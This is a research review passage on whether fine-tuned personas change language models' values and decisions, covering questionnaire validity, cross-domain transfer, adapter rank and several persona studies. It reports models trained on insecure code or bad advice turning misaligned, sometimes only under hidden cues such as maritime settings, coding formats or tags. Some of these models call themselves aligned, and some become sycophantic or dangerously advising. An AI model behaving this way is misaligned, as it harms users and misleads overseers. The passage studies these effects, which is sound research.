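The researchers then wrote preference data in which the opinions did differ. They had a larger Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. Training the 3B Llama model to prefer the supportive replies had very different effects on its support for immigration, depending on the method:

| Training method | Change in probability of support |
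|---|---|
| DPO | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| PPO | 0.00 |

When the opposing replies were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition. PPO again had almost no effect, probably because it penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

Comparing standard and opposed pairs is about as close as these experiments come to separating style from values. The comparison supports the earlier argument about DPO, that a model learns a decision most readily when the two replies differ in little else. But the opposed pairs also focused on the tested topics, while the standard datasets cover many subjects, so the models trained on opposed pairs had more relevant examples. None of the datasets was built around one character's voice.

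### What a questionnaire measures

Even a large, reliable change in questionnaire answers may not carry over to ordinary conversation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two measures of the same ten values. One was the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), in which respondents rate 40 short descriptions. The other used a model's probability of giving particular replies to 104 real questions from users and advice columns.

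Each of those questions came with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies resembled their own thinking, and had also filled in questionnaires about themselves. If people who cared about tradition tended to identify with a reply, the researchers tagged that reply with tradition. A model's score $V_c$ for a value $c$ comes from averaging twice, first within each question and then across questions:

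$$m(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(a_i\mid q),\qquad V_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}m(q_j).$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the replies to question $q$ that carry the tag $c$, $p(a_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $a_i$, and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the questions that have at least one such reply. Suppose one question has two replies tagged with tradition, with log-probabilities of −40 and −60, and another has one, with a log-probability of −70. The averages for the two questions are −50 and −70, so the model's score for tradition is their average, −60. If training raises this score relative to the scores for other values, the model has become more inclined to write replies like those tagged with tradition.

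Song and colleagues tested eight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Two versions of the values questionnaire ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the PVQ-40 questionnaire and the probabilities the models assigned to replies was only 0.31. Long replies have low total probabilities, so the researchers repeated the comparison with an average per token, and the two methods still disagreed. People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, predicted which replies they would identify with.

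The researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. For each model, they measured how much each value changed on PVQ-40 and on the probability measure, then computed the cosine between the two sets of changes. A cosine of 1 would mean that the same values rose and fell in the same proportions, 0 that the patterns were unrelated, and −1 that they were opposite. The average was −0.10. Instruction tuning had changed both sets of scores, but a developer could have learned almost nothing from the questionnaire alone about which values had become more prominent in the replies.

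One likely reason is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide such clues. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewrite, the share of variation in a model's answers that depended on which trait an item was about fell from 49% to 24% for the personality questionnaire.

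For PVQ-40, instruction tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% with the original items, but left it at about 45% with the rewritten ones. With only four pairs of models, this at most suggests that fine-tuning partly taught the models to recognise a value by name and give the expected answer.

In persona research, the probability measure has its own weakness because the wording of its replies is fixed. A model fine-tuned to talk like a pirate would assign low probabilities to all five replies, though slightly higher ones to those with rougher wording, whatever values they expressed. Researchers could avoid this by rewriting all five in the persona's voice before comparing them.

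Prompted personas show the same disagreement between the two methods. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as members of eight demographic groups, then compared the resulting changes with real differences between Europeans. The average cosine with the human differences was 0.60 on the PVQ-40 questionnaire but −0.03 on the probability measure. A right-wing persona, for instance, moved the questionnaire answers in roughly the same direction as the human difference (0.70) but moved the replies in roughly the opposite direction (−0.69).

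Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar gap using behavioural tests. Six of their 12 instruction-tuned models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly increased their self-rated agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95). The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas, first alone and then with a user's conflicting opinion, and recorded whether they changed their answers to conform. The prompt's effect on this kind of sycophancy was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two coefficients come from different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. An agreeable person could also disagree politely about a moral dilemma, although Han and colleagues chose the test because human studies led them to expect a link between agreeableness and sycophancy.

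Without persona prompts, self-reported traits also predicted behavior poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and barely half of those had the same direction as in people. In the largest Qwen model, 82% of associations had the expected direction, but the smaller Llama and Qwen models did no better than chance.

These results reverse the order one might expect if fine-tuning taught only a manner of speaking. Stated values may be among the easier things to change, because a statement about values is text that a model can learn to produce. Han and colleagues offer some support for this from fine-tuning as well as prompting. In their six pairs of small and mid-sized models, the instruction-tuned versions described themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than the base versions did.

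But emergent misalignment can produce the opposite pattern. The model that Weckauff and colleagues trained on bad security advice gave harmful replies while still identifying itself as aligned. Its training data showed bad conduct but contained no self-descriptions. This fits the idea that models learn most readily whatever their data contains, whether statements or conduct. That idea can't fully explain the results, though, because training on bad medical and financial advice also changed the models' self-descriptions.

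### How large a shift has to be

Fine-tuning can also move an average score without changing what a model favours. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and had them answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. If a persona goes from agreeing mildly with an item to agreeing as strongly as possible, its average rises even though it hasn't changed sides.

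Fine-tuning on secure code produced an increase more than half as large, raising the share to 48%. Researchers who compare a persona adapter only with the untrained model might therefore attribute to the persona a change that almost any fine-tuning would have caused. On a personality questionnaire, however, only the insecure code had this effect. Costa and Vicente's smallest model had 35 billion parameters, so smaller models may respond differently.

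More extreme answers don't fully explain the Bielik result, because the Chinese personas started near the bottom of the scale and moved up. But Czolgowski and Iyasele used one wording and trained one adapter per model. Another adapter trained on the same data could give different answers if a different random seed set its starting weights and the order of its examples.

In this example with invented numbers, researchers train four adapters on the same persona data, changing only the random seed. They ask each adapter to rate the importance of tradition on a ten-point scale, using three wordings of the question. The table gives each answer minus the untrained model's answer to the same wording.

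| Seed | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | +1.2 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

A team that trained only with seed 3 and used wording A would report that the persona made the model much more traditional, while a team that used only seed 4 and wording B would report the opposite.

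The overall average rise is 0.6. The four seed averages have a standard deviation of 0.65, so the standard error of their mean is $0.65/\sqrt{4} = 0.32$. With four seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side, from about −0.4 to 1.6, so the data are compatible with no change. The results vary about as much across the three wordings as across the seeds, and allowing for other possible wordings would widen the interval further.

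Training adapters with more seeds would help more than asking each adapter the question 100 times, which would only give a more precise estimate of that adapter's answer to that wording. If eight seeds gave the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.1, just enough to conclude that training on this data raises the score for these three wordings.

Czolgowski and Iyasele's significance test compared scores for the five target personas before and after training. It shows that Bielik's improvement was consistent across them, but it can't show that a second training run would produce the same improvement, since all five post-training scores came from the same adapter.

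### One character, two sets of training text

To test whether a model trained on a character's voice also adopts the character's values, researchers could train one model on text that has the voice but doesn't state the values, and another on text that has both. They would then ask both models the same questions.

Suppose the character is an old sailor who talks colourfully and puts loyalty to friends above obeying rules. For the voice-only set, the researchers would take everyday questions about recipes, weather or bicycle repair and rewrite the original model's answers in the sailor's voice without changing the content. For the value-bearing set, they would replace some of these with questions about loyalty and rules, answered according to the sailor's judgement. Both sets would be the same length. They would also train a control adapter on the everyday questions with ordinary answers,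 to show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

The voice-only set should not include questions about loyalty answered with the original model's judgement. Those answers would train the sailor to hold the assistant's values, so finding no change later would prove little.

The test would need several seeds and wordings, and items that don't name the value they measure. If the voice-only adapters answered like the control adapters while the value-bearing ones moved towards loyalty, this would be strong evidence that a voice alone doesn't change stated values. If the voice-only adapters moved towards loyalty too, they must have generalised from the way the sailor talks to what he values. This is a real possibility, because the model trained on archaic bird names went on to answer as if it were the 19th century.

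The researchers could also give the sailor an atypical value, such as a lifelong disapproval of alcohol, and mention it only in the value-bearing set. If the output of the model trained only on his voice still favored rum, that attitude would have come from the sailors in its pretraining text.

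## Whether the persona carries over to new topics, formats and decisions

A questionnaire shows how a model describes itself, but most developers care more about what it does on prompts unlike its training data. A model trained on a persona's chats about films may later have to answer a tax question or write an email. If fine-tuning taught the model only the persona's markers, we would expect the persona to fade as the topic or format changes, and the model's decisions to stay as they were before fine-tuning.

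The first part of that expectation is weaker than it looks, because markers can also carry over to new topics. A model that has learned to begin every reply with "Well, now" can do so on any subject. A judgement that persists across new topics is therefore stronger evidence of a learned persona than a phrase that does.

### New topics

Mukherjee and colleagues studied two personas whose training data consists mostly of bad judgements. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice. In one training example, it tells a beginner skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip protective gear. The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes, for instance that someone with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor.

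The researchers trained the unsafe persona on either medical advice or extreme sports, then tested it on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. They trained the sycophantic persona on legal or medical questions and tested it on subjects such as finance and sport. All five models were mid-sized: Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from the rest. They trained each model many times with different settings, including learning rates from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, so that it barely learned the persona in some runs and learned it almost completely in others.

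Each run gives two numbers, the persona elicitation rate on the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, and the rate on a new subject, $p_{\text{out}}$. Mukherjee and colleagues converted both with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 16% is about −1. This stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%, where raw percentages bunch together. They then fitted a straight line:

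$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The slope $\beta$ is how much the converted out-of-domain rate rises for each unit increase in the converted in-domain rate. The intercept $\alpha$ sets the out-of-domain rate for a model that shows the persona in half of its in-domain replies.

For most pairs of subjects, runs from all five models fell close to a single line. With medical training and DIY questions, the line explained 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, weight decay, training length or adapter rank mostly moved a model along the line. A developer who used these settings to reduce unsafe DIY advice would usually get a model that had also learned less of the medical persona.

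The line was less reliable for a model left out of the fit. When the researchers predicted the fifth model's results from the other four, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing that model's average. The typical error was about ten percentage points. OLMo was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 for medical questions after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

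Training on bad advice about one subject led to bad advice about others in every model family tested. Learned vocabulary alone can't easily explain this, since a skateboarding example contains few words that would be useful in bad advice about wiring. The models may have learned a habit of reassuring people without caveats, which is somewhere between a manner and a value. The training replies tend to be confident and reassuring and to leave out warnings, and the judge is instructed to count playing down a serious risk as unsafe, so a model with this habit would score as unsafe on nearly any subject.

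Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 replies about medicine and DIY using the stricter rubric from the original research on emergent misalignment. Under this rubric, 4.3% of the replies were misaligned, whereas the main judge had rated 25.4% unsafe. On DIY questions, the main judge rated replies unsafe 34 to 96 percentage points more often for models trained on bad medical advice than for models trained on good medical advice. Under the stricter rubric, the difference was never more than ten points. The lines had similar slopes under both rubrics, so the finding that the persona transfers is fairly secure. But the judge affects how much of what transfers is classed as recklessness rather than a confident tone with the warnings missing.

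### Training only the first or the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 28 to 64 in these models, and chooses its next token from the output of the last one. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. With medical training data and DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

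To see what these slopes mean in percentages, assume an intercept of −0.5 for both lines. (The slopes are measured, but this intercept is invented for the example.) If a model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, the probit of that rate is 1.28. With the first three layers trained, the line gives

$$-0.5 + 0.63 \times 1.28 = 0.31,$$

which converts back to 62% unsafe answers on DIY. With the last three layers trained, it gives $-0.5 + 0.37 \times 1.28 = -0.03$, or 49%. The table repeats the calculation for other in-domain rates.

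| Unsafe answers on medicine | Predicted for DIY, first three layers trained | Predicted for DIY, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

If the lines have equal intercepts, the flatter one predicts less transfer when the in-domain rate is above 50% and more transfer when it is below 50%. A smaller slope alone therefore doesn't show that training the last layers limits transfer.

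Mukherjee and colleagues checked this by pairing runs in which the two kinds of training produced in-domain rates within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, the last-layer model's out-of-domain rate was lower by a median of only two points. In many of these pairs, though, neither model had learned much of the persona, so there was little to transfer. When both models showed the persona on at least half of the in-domain questions, the median gap was 28 points, and the last-layer model had the lower rate in 94% of comparisons.

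Personas trained in the last few layers transfer less well, which suggests that a model might learn a shallow persona there. Training the first layers changes the input to every later layer, so it can alter how the model processes a question on any subject. Training the last layers leaves most of that processing unchanged and changes how the model turns the result into words. Those layers would therefore be a natural place to store a persona that consisted only of output habits.

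But a persona stored in the last layers can be shallow and still affect judgement rather than style. In one of the researchers' examples, a Qwen 14B model with only its last three layers trained gave unsafe medical advice but safe advice on other subjects. A verbal habit such as "Well, now" might instead spread to every subject, even if the model learned it in the last layers, because using it does not depend on what the question is about.

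The sycophantic persona behaved more like the verbal habit. It appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that new subjects are, in effect, in-domain. The format of the training examples may explain this. In several of them, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, and the reply begins with something like "You are absolutely right". If questions about finance follow the same pattern, a model only needs to learn to agree with the stated belief, whatever the subject. The persona that transferred best may therefore be the easiest to reduce to a rule, so wide transfer may not show that a model has learned a persona in depth.

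Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain why the choice of layers to train makes this difference. When they steered Qwen 14B by adding an unsafe direction to its activations, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope did not fall steadily from early layers to late ones. This is evidence against the explanation that early layers contain the directions for broad traits and that training there changes those directions. They also found the same decline in a task unrelated to personas, in which Qwen 14B answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was then tested on passages from other sources and in other languages. The cause may be something general about how fine-tuning works at different depths.

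### Personas that appear only near their training topic

A model whose persona disappears on a new topic may still have learned more than a few surface features. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both much larger than the models above, on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish.

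The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions for emergent misalignment. The researchers then gave the questions a maritime setting. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

These rates are low, but the questions were not about poisoning food. On prompts close to its training topic, the model had generalised from bad recipes to other kinds of bad conduct. Dubiński and colleagues describe this as a conditional persona, one that a model adopts only when the prompt contains certain cues. A developer who tested the model on ordinary topics would see no bad conduct, whether the model had learned a broad but conditional persona or no persona at all.

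### From chat to email

Changing the format is a harder test than changing the topic, because persona data is nearly always chat. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues tested their personas in chat, with new messages and with instructions to drop the role. Researchers who re-tested the released models in 2026 had them write emails as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by calling software tools.

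The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and ten of the original eleven personas. They left out the misaligned persona because its adapters had separate access restrictions. This limits the email test, since that persona was the most likely to change what an email recommended. For the chat test, they gave each model 300 user messages and no system prompt. For the email test, they gave it a long system prompt describing its tools and situation, followed by a task. The model issued commands and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers then ran the body of the email through the style classifier that Maiya and colleagues had trained.

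| Text given to the classifier | F1 score across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chat replies, fully trained models | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Emails, fully trained models | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| Emails, after the distillation stage only | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Random guessing among eleven personas | about 0.09 |

The re-test first reproduced Maiya and colleagues' result in chat, with scores close to the originals. On emails, every model's score fell by at least 30 points, and by more for some personas than others. The email scores were still well above chance, and the introspection stage, in which the models trained on their own reflections, helped as it had in chat.

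The drop may arise partly because the models learned a way of chatting and partly because the classifier was also trained on chat. A sarcastic chat reply can tease the user directly, while a sarcastic email to a supplier might consist of one very dry sentence about the delivery date. The classifier could miss that sentence even if any human reader would notice it. Retraining the classifier on emails written by models with the persona in their prompts, or asking people to sort the emails, would show how much of the drop is due to the classifier.

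The other objection is that a model perhaps ought to drop its persona when writing an email for a user, because the email goes out in the user's name. A human secretary with a dark sense of humour would probably keep it out of an employer's letters, and that wouldn't suggest the secretary's character was superficial. On this reading, the models scored low partly because they understood the task.

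Researchers could test this objection by asking the same models to write the same emails in ordinary chat, without tools. If the persona disappeared there too, the cause would be the email format and not the agent's system prompt and commands. They could also look for the persona in what the assistant writes as itself, such as its messages telling the user what it has done.

Even a perfect classifier would not show whether the model had learned the persona's values, because it only detects style. Suppose the loving model has to email a customer about a late payment and sees in the records that the customer's husband has just died. It might offer another month to pay in a plain business email that no classifier would label loving. The decision to offer more time would be better evidence of the persona than the email's wording.

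### When the format changes decisions

The evidence on decisions in new formats is mixed. The best of the risk-averse Qwen adapters that Dhoot and colleagues trained kept choosing well when the question format changed. The new formats included acting through a tool call and dividing a budget without a list of options.

A model can learn the format of careful answers without learning to be cautious. Dhoot and colleagues trained some models directly on correct answers to multiple-choice gambles. When the list of options was removed, these models often kept the layout of their training examples but committed the whole budget to the gamble.

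Trait lists worked better in all four models when they said what kind of agent the model was ("I am risk-averse") than when they gave a procedure to follow for a certain kind of decision. Dhoot and colleagues connect this with the persona selection model, in which a statement about oneself is evidence of who is speaking, but a procedure is tied to a situation.

A format can also bring out behavior that is otherwise absent. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the system prompt told them to format their answers as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, though the questions were still about things like making money or having a wish granted.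 In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models on insecure code alone and then on helpful and harmless replies. After 10,000 of these replies, prompts with coding cues still brought out misaligned answers.

This matters for the email test because a persona that is missing from one format may still be present in another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how the spread of a learned behaviour depends on which persona the training context brings out and how that persona relates to the model's default one. It contrasts cases where a behaviour spreads to many other contexts with cases where describing the trait in the training prompt makes it rarer elsewhere.

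Training in the target format does not guarantee success either. *AgentHabit* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on records of a Claude Opus model carrying out everyday tasks, to see whether Gemma would pick up Opus's habits as an agent. On new tasks, a score for how similarly the two models behaved went from 0.604 to 0.601 after SFT and to 0.607 after DPO, and neither change was statistically significant. The trained models still behaved much like the original Gemma. The experiment did not involve a persona, and a different amount of training might have worked better, but the result suggests that an agent's conduct may not be as easy to copy as a chatbot's tone.

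### Claiming an identity and acting on it

The most direct way to test whether a persona affects a model's decisions is to measure the model's identity and conduct separately. *Personascope* (2026), by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, runs models through 30 tests and combines some of the results into two scores from 0 to 1. *Persona-adoption depth* measures how firmly a model speaks as the character, based on whether it gives the character's name, denies being an AI, and continues to do so when told to step out of any role. *Value drift* measures how much the persona changes the model's responses to harmful requests and to moral questions, such as what society should do about people who can't contribute economically.

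The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways: a two-sentence system prompt, 32 examples in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that linked the persona to a pair of tags so that it would appear only when the tags did.

| How GPT-4.1 acquired the persona | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
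| Fine-tuning with tags, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When Berczi and colleagues asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused in the usual assistant's voice, while the ordinary fine-tuned version suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past. A developer who had only asked the models who they were would not have discovered this difference.

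The tagged version is relevant to the third view, that fine-tuning selects a character the model already knows. Its training data, which Berczi and colleagues describe as benign facts, had not taught it to recommend restrictive media laws or charging journalists with threats to national security, but it did so when the tags were present. However, its average value drift was only 0.09, so it did not adopt the character's values on most questions.

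With two personas from outside the main experiment, the model claimed the persona's identity but refused harmful requests about as often as the ordinary assistant. Spiral is a mystical voice that GPT-4o adopts after reading a short, repetitive seed text. It scored 0.81 for depth, and a version with a longer introduction scored 0.93. In the Spiral voice, the model still refused all 40 harmful requests and did well on the moral questions. Thor emerged in models at the UK's AI Security Institute after training had made them misaligned, and it describes itself as an AI that exposes threats to the AI community. Berczi and colleagues brought it back with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor every time but also refused all 40 harmful requests.

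These cases show that a model can adopt a name and a voice without becoming more willing to do harm. They are weaker evidence that it can adopt a character without the character's values. Nothing about Spiral suggests it would want to help someone make a poisonous gas, so its refusals may be in character, as the nonchalant model's refusal to help with steroids was. Thor has more reason to break rules, but its depth score was only 0.51, and under pressure it soon went back to sounding like a helpful assistant.

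Varying the Voldemort prompt is more informative, because Voldemort would certainly decide differently from an assistant. When the whole system prompt was "You are Lord Voldemort.", depth was 0.85 but value drift was only 0.18. Drift was between 0.56 and 0.66 with four longer prompts that added an instruction to stay in character or to answer as Voldemort would. The name alone therefore produced most of the voice. GPT-4.1 could evidently also produce the advice Voldemort would give, but it mostly did so only when the prompt included such an instruction. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that prompts for agreeableness changed a model's self-description without making it more sycophantic.

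Berczi and colleagues also found no configuration that combined a shallow identity with high value drift. They take this to suggest that a model's conduct does not change unless it adopts the identity. But nearly all of their configurations were attempts to install a named character, so the combination may be missing because of what they chose to test. The model that Weckauff and colleagues trained on bad security advice is a possible example of it, since it gave harmful replies while describing itself as an aligned AI.

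The results have limited bearing on small models with adapters. The main experiment used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, but only GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, and only with two personas, Voldemort and Stalin. Model families also differed a great deal. Under the Voldemort system prompt, Llama scored 0.96 for depth and Claude 0.35, so there is little basis for guessing what a 3B model would do.

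The value drift score also counts only changes towards harm. Five of its six components measure refusals or alignment, and the sixth measures whether the character claims knowledge it could not have. This is why Marie Curie, the researchers' harmless comparison, showed deep adoption and almost no drift. If the persona had made the model value scientific work above family life, or thrift above comfort, the score would not have changed. For most commercial personas, these are the changes a developer would want to know about.

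Most of the scores are based on eight samples per question, and the wording of a question could greatly change the result. In one test of the tagged model, a leading question produced the expected answer 80% of the time and an open question never did. Berczi and colleagues use the open versions for their main scores. A second judge model gave similar results for the four Voldemorts. They did not repeat the fine-tuning to measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

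### Personality-tuned speakers in social scenes

Krabbe and Shi fine-tuned two models closer to the size at issue, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, on forum posts and everyday dialogues labelled by personality type. They then had the models play two people in three situations unlike an internet forum: colleagues discussing who should lead the next meeting, aid workers planning how to distribute medical goods after a disaster, and neighbours arguing in a supermarket because one of them is not wearing a compulsory mask.

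Each model produced 225 dialogues from prompts that gave the speaker's Myers-Briggs type, and three judge models predicted the types from the text. The table shows how often their verdict matched the intended type on each of the four dimensions.

| Model | Extraverted or introverted | Sensing or intuitive | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, not fine-tuned | 59.6% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
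| Ministral 8B, rank 16 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| Ministral 8B, rank 32 | 44.9% | 52.4% | 72.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, not fine-tuned | 53.3% | 60.4% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 45.8% | 52.9% | 77.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 32 | 42.9% | 54.9% | 75.8% | 66.9% |

Fine-tuning made the personalities harder to recognise on every dimension, for both models and at both adapter settings. All but one of the differences from the original models were statistically significant. The personalities were also harder to recognise on average in each of the three situations, so one badly chosen scene can't explain the result.

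Fine-tuning did change the wording, and the share of distinct two-word phrases in Qwen's dialogues rose from 43% to about 55%. This is similar to what the first view predicts, since the models picked up some of the writing style of their training data but did not get better at expressing the writers' personalities.

However, the models may not have learned any personality to carry over. Krabbe and Shi did not measure how well the fine-tuned models could write a forum post as a given type, which Mukherjee and colleagues would call the in-domain rate. Low scores in the supermarket could therefore mean that the models had learned the types but failed to apply them in a new setting, or that they had never learned them. The second seems quite likely, because a typical forum post contains little evidence of its writer's type, and the classifier that labelled the dialogues made errors. The judges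 also disagreed about the speakers so often that Krabbe and Shi advise caution about the whole comparison.

The experiment also did not measure decisions. The scenes contained many, such as who gives way over the meeting and whether the neighbour puts on a mask, but the judges recorded only the personality they saw in the dialogue. Counting how each scene ended, and checking whether the ending changed with the speakers' types, would have taken little extra work.

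### A test that the voice cannot influence

To test whether a persona's judgement carries over, researchers need a task where the persona's voice cannot affect the score. They could reuse the invented sailor who puts loyalty to friends above rules, training one adapter on his voice alone, one on his voice and judgements, and a control on ordinary answers. The training chats would cover subjects like family and sport. The models would then work as agents in a company's expenses system, where they could only approve or flag each claim. Some claims with a missing receipt would come from an old friend of the person the agent works for, and others from a stranger.

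Comparing friends with strangers distinguishes a model that favors friends from one that approves everything. The researchers would also have to measure how often each model sides with friends in ordinary chat, and compare models with similar rates. Otherwise they could mistake a model that had learned little for one whose learning failed to transfer. They should include models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, for which there is almost no evidence about decisions in a new format, and train each adapter with several random seeds.

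If the adapter trained on the sailor's judgements approved the friend's claims and flagged the stranger's, his loyalty would have carried over to a new topic and format, even without his vocabulary. If it flagged both, as the control adapter did, the researchers could add a line of sailor's talk to the system prompt and run the test again. If the model then favoured the friend, and did so more strongly than the control model given the same line, it would have learned the judgement but applied it only when prompted with the sailor's voice.

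## Whether adapter rank and model size set the limit

Persona experiments mostly use adapters with a rank between 8 and 64 and models with at least 7 billion parameters. If a smaller setup fails to reproduce a persona's judgement, the adapter may be too small to learn it, in which case a higher rank would help. Or the model may lack an ability that no adapter can supply, such as recognising the situations in which the character would act differently.

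The effects of adapter rank and model size are easy to confuse because an adapter of a given rank has fewer weights on a smaller model, so comparing two models at the same rank also changes the adapter's size. Halving a model's width halves the adapter for each matrix, and halving the number of layers halves the total again. With both halved, a rank-16 adapter has a quarter as many weights as it would on the larger model.

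### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. They used two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and searched for the best learning rate for each rank. High-rank adapters lowered the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then improved more slowly, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner. In a 1B model, though, high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

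Thinking Machines conclude that an adapter matches full fine-tuning when it covers all the layers and has enough trainable parameters to hold the information it has to learn. They estimate the amount of information from the loss, which is usually about one bit per token for this kind of text. This gives an upper limit on how much information a model would need to store to memorise the dataset word for word. They also cite earlier research that found networks can hold about two bits per parameter.

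A persona dataset of 3,000 replies with 200 tokens each has 600,000 tokens, so memorising it takes about 600,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits, ten times as much. The table gives the same estimate for other ranks and for a model with half the width and half the layers.

| Rank | Capacity on Llama 3.1 8B | Capacity on the smaller model |
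|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million bits | 1.5 million bits |
| 16 | 96 million bits | 24 million bits |
| 64 | 384 million bits | 96 million bits |

Every adapter in the table could store the 3,000 replies. Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens per persona across their two stages. Storing that many would need rank 3 on the 8B model and rank 10 on the smaller one, both well below the rank 64 they used.

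This is a rough calculation. The figure of two bits per parameter comes from very long training on artificial data, and a model can learn to generalise from a dataset without memorising it. But the margins are wide enough that storage probably doesn't limit a persona adapter. Li and colleagues blamed the limited capacity of an 8B model when their interview adapters got facts about people wrong. But at 200 tokens per answer, each person's 1,375 answers would come to about 275,000 bits, which even a rank-1 adapter could hold. The errors are more likely to have occurred because many of the facts appeared only once or twice.

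An adapter with enough capacity may still learn the voice without the judgement. Thinking Machines measured loss, which could be nearly the same for two adapters even if only one had learned what the character would advise. In the invented example of the padded expenses, the judgement accounted for only about a tenth of the possible fall in loss.

The choice of matrices also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter of almost the same size on the MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters. Krabbe and Shi trained only attention matrices, so their speakers' weak personalities may have been due more to the adapter's placement than to its rank.

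The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in very short runs. A developer who reuses the rate from full fine-tuning will probably train the adapter too little and may then wrongly conclude that its rank was too low.

### Ten adapters for five traits

The capacity estimate suggests that a low rank should be enough for a persona, and *Persona Cartography* tests this on personality traits. The researchers trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait, plus a control. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion.

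The teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected replies, unlike in Maiya and colleagues' method. This reportedly reduced unwanted changes in other traits and made the adapters for raising and lowering a trait more nearly opposite. It probably helps because replies from different models differ in many ways unrelated to the trait. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher instead of GLM 4.5 Air produced adapters that behaved essentially the same way.

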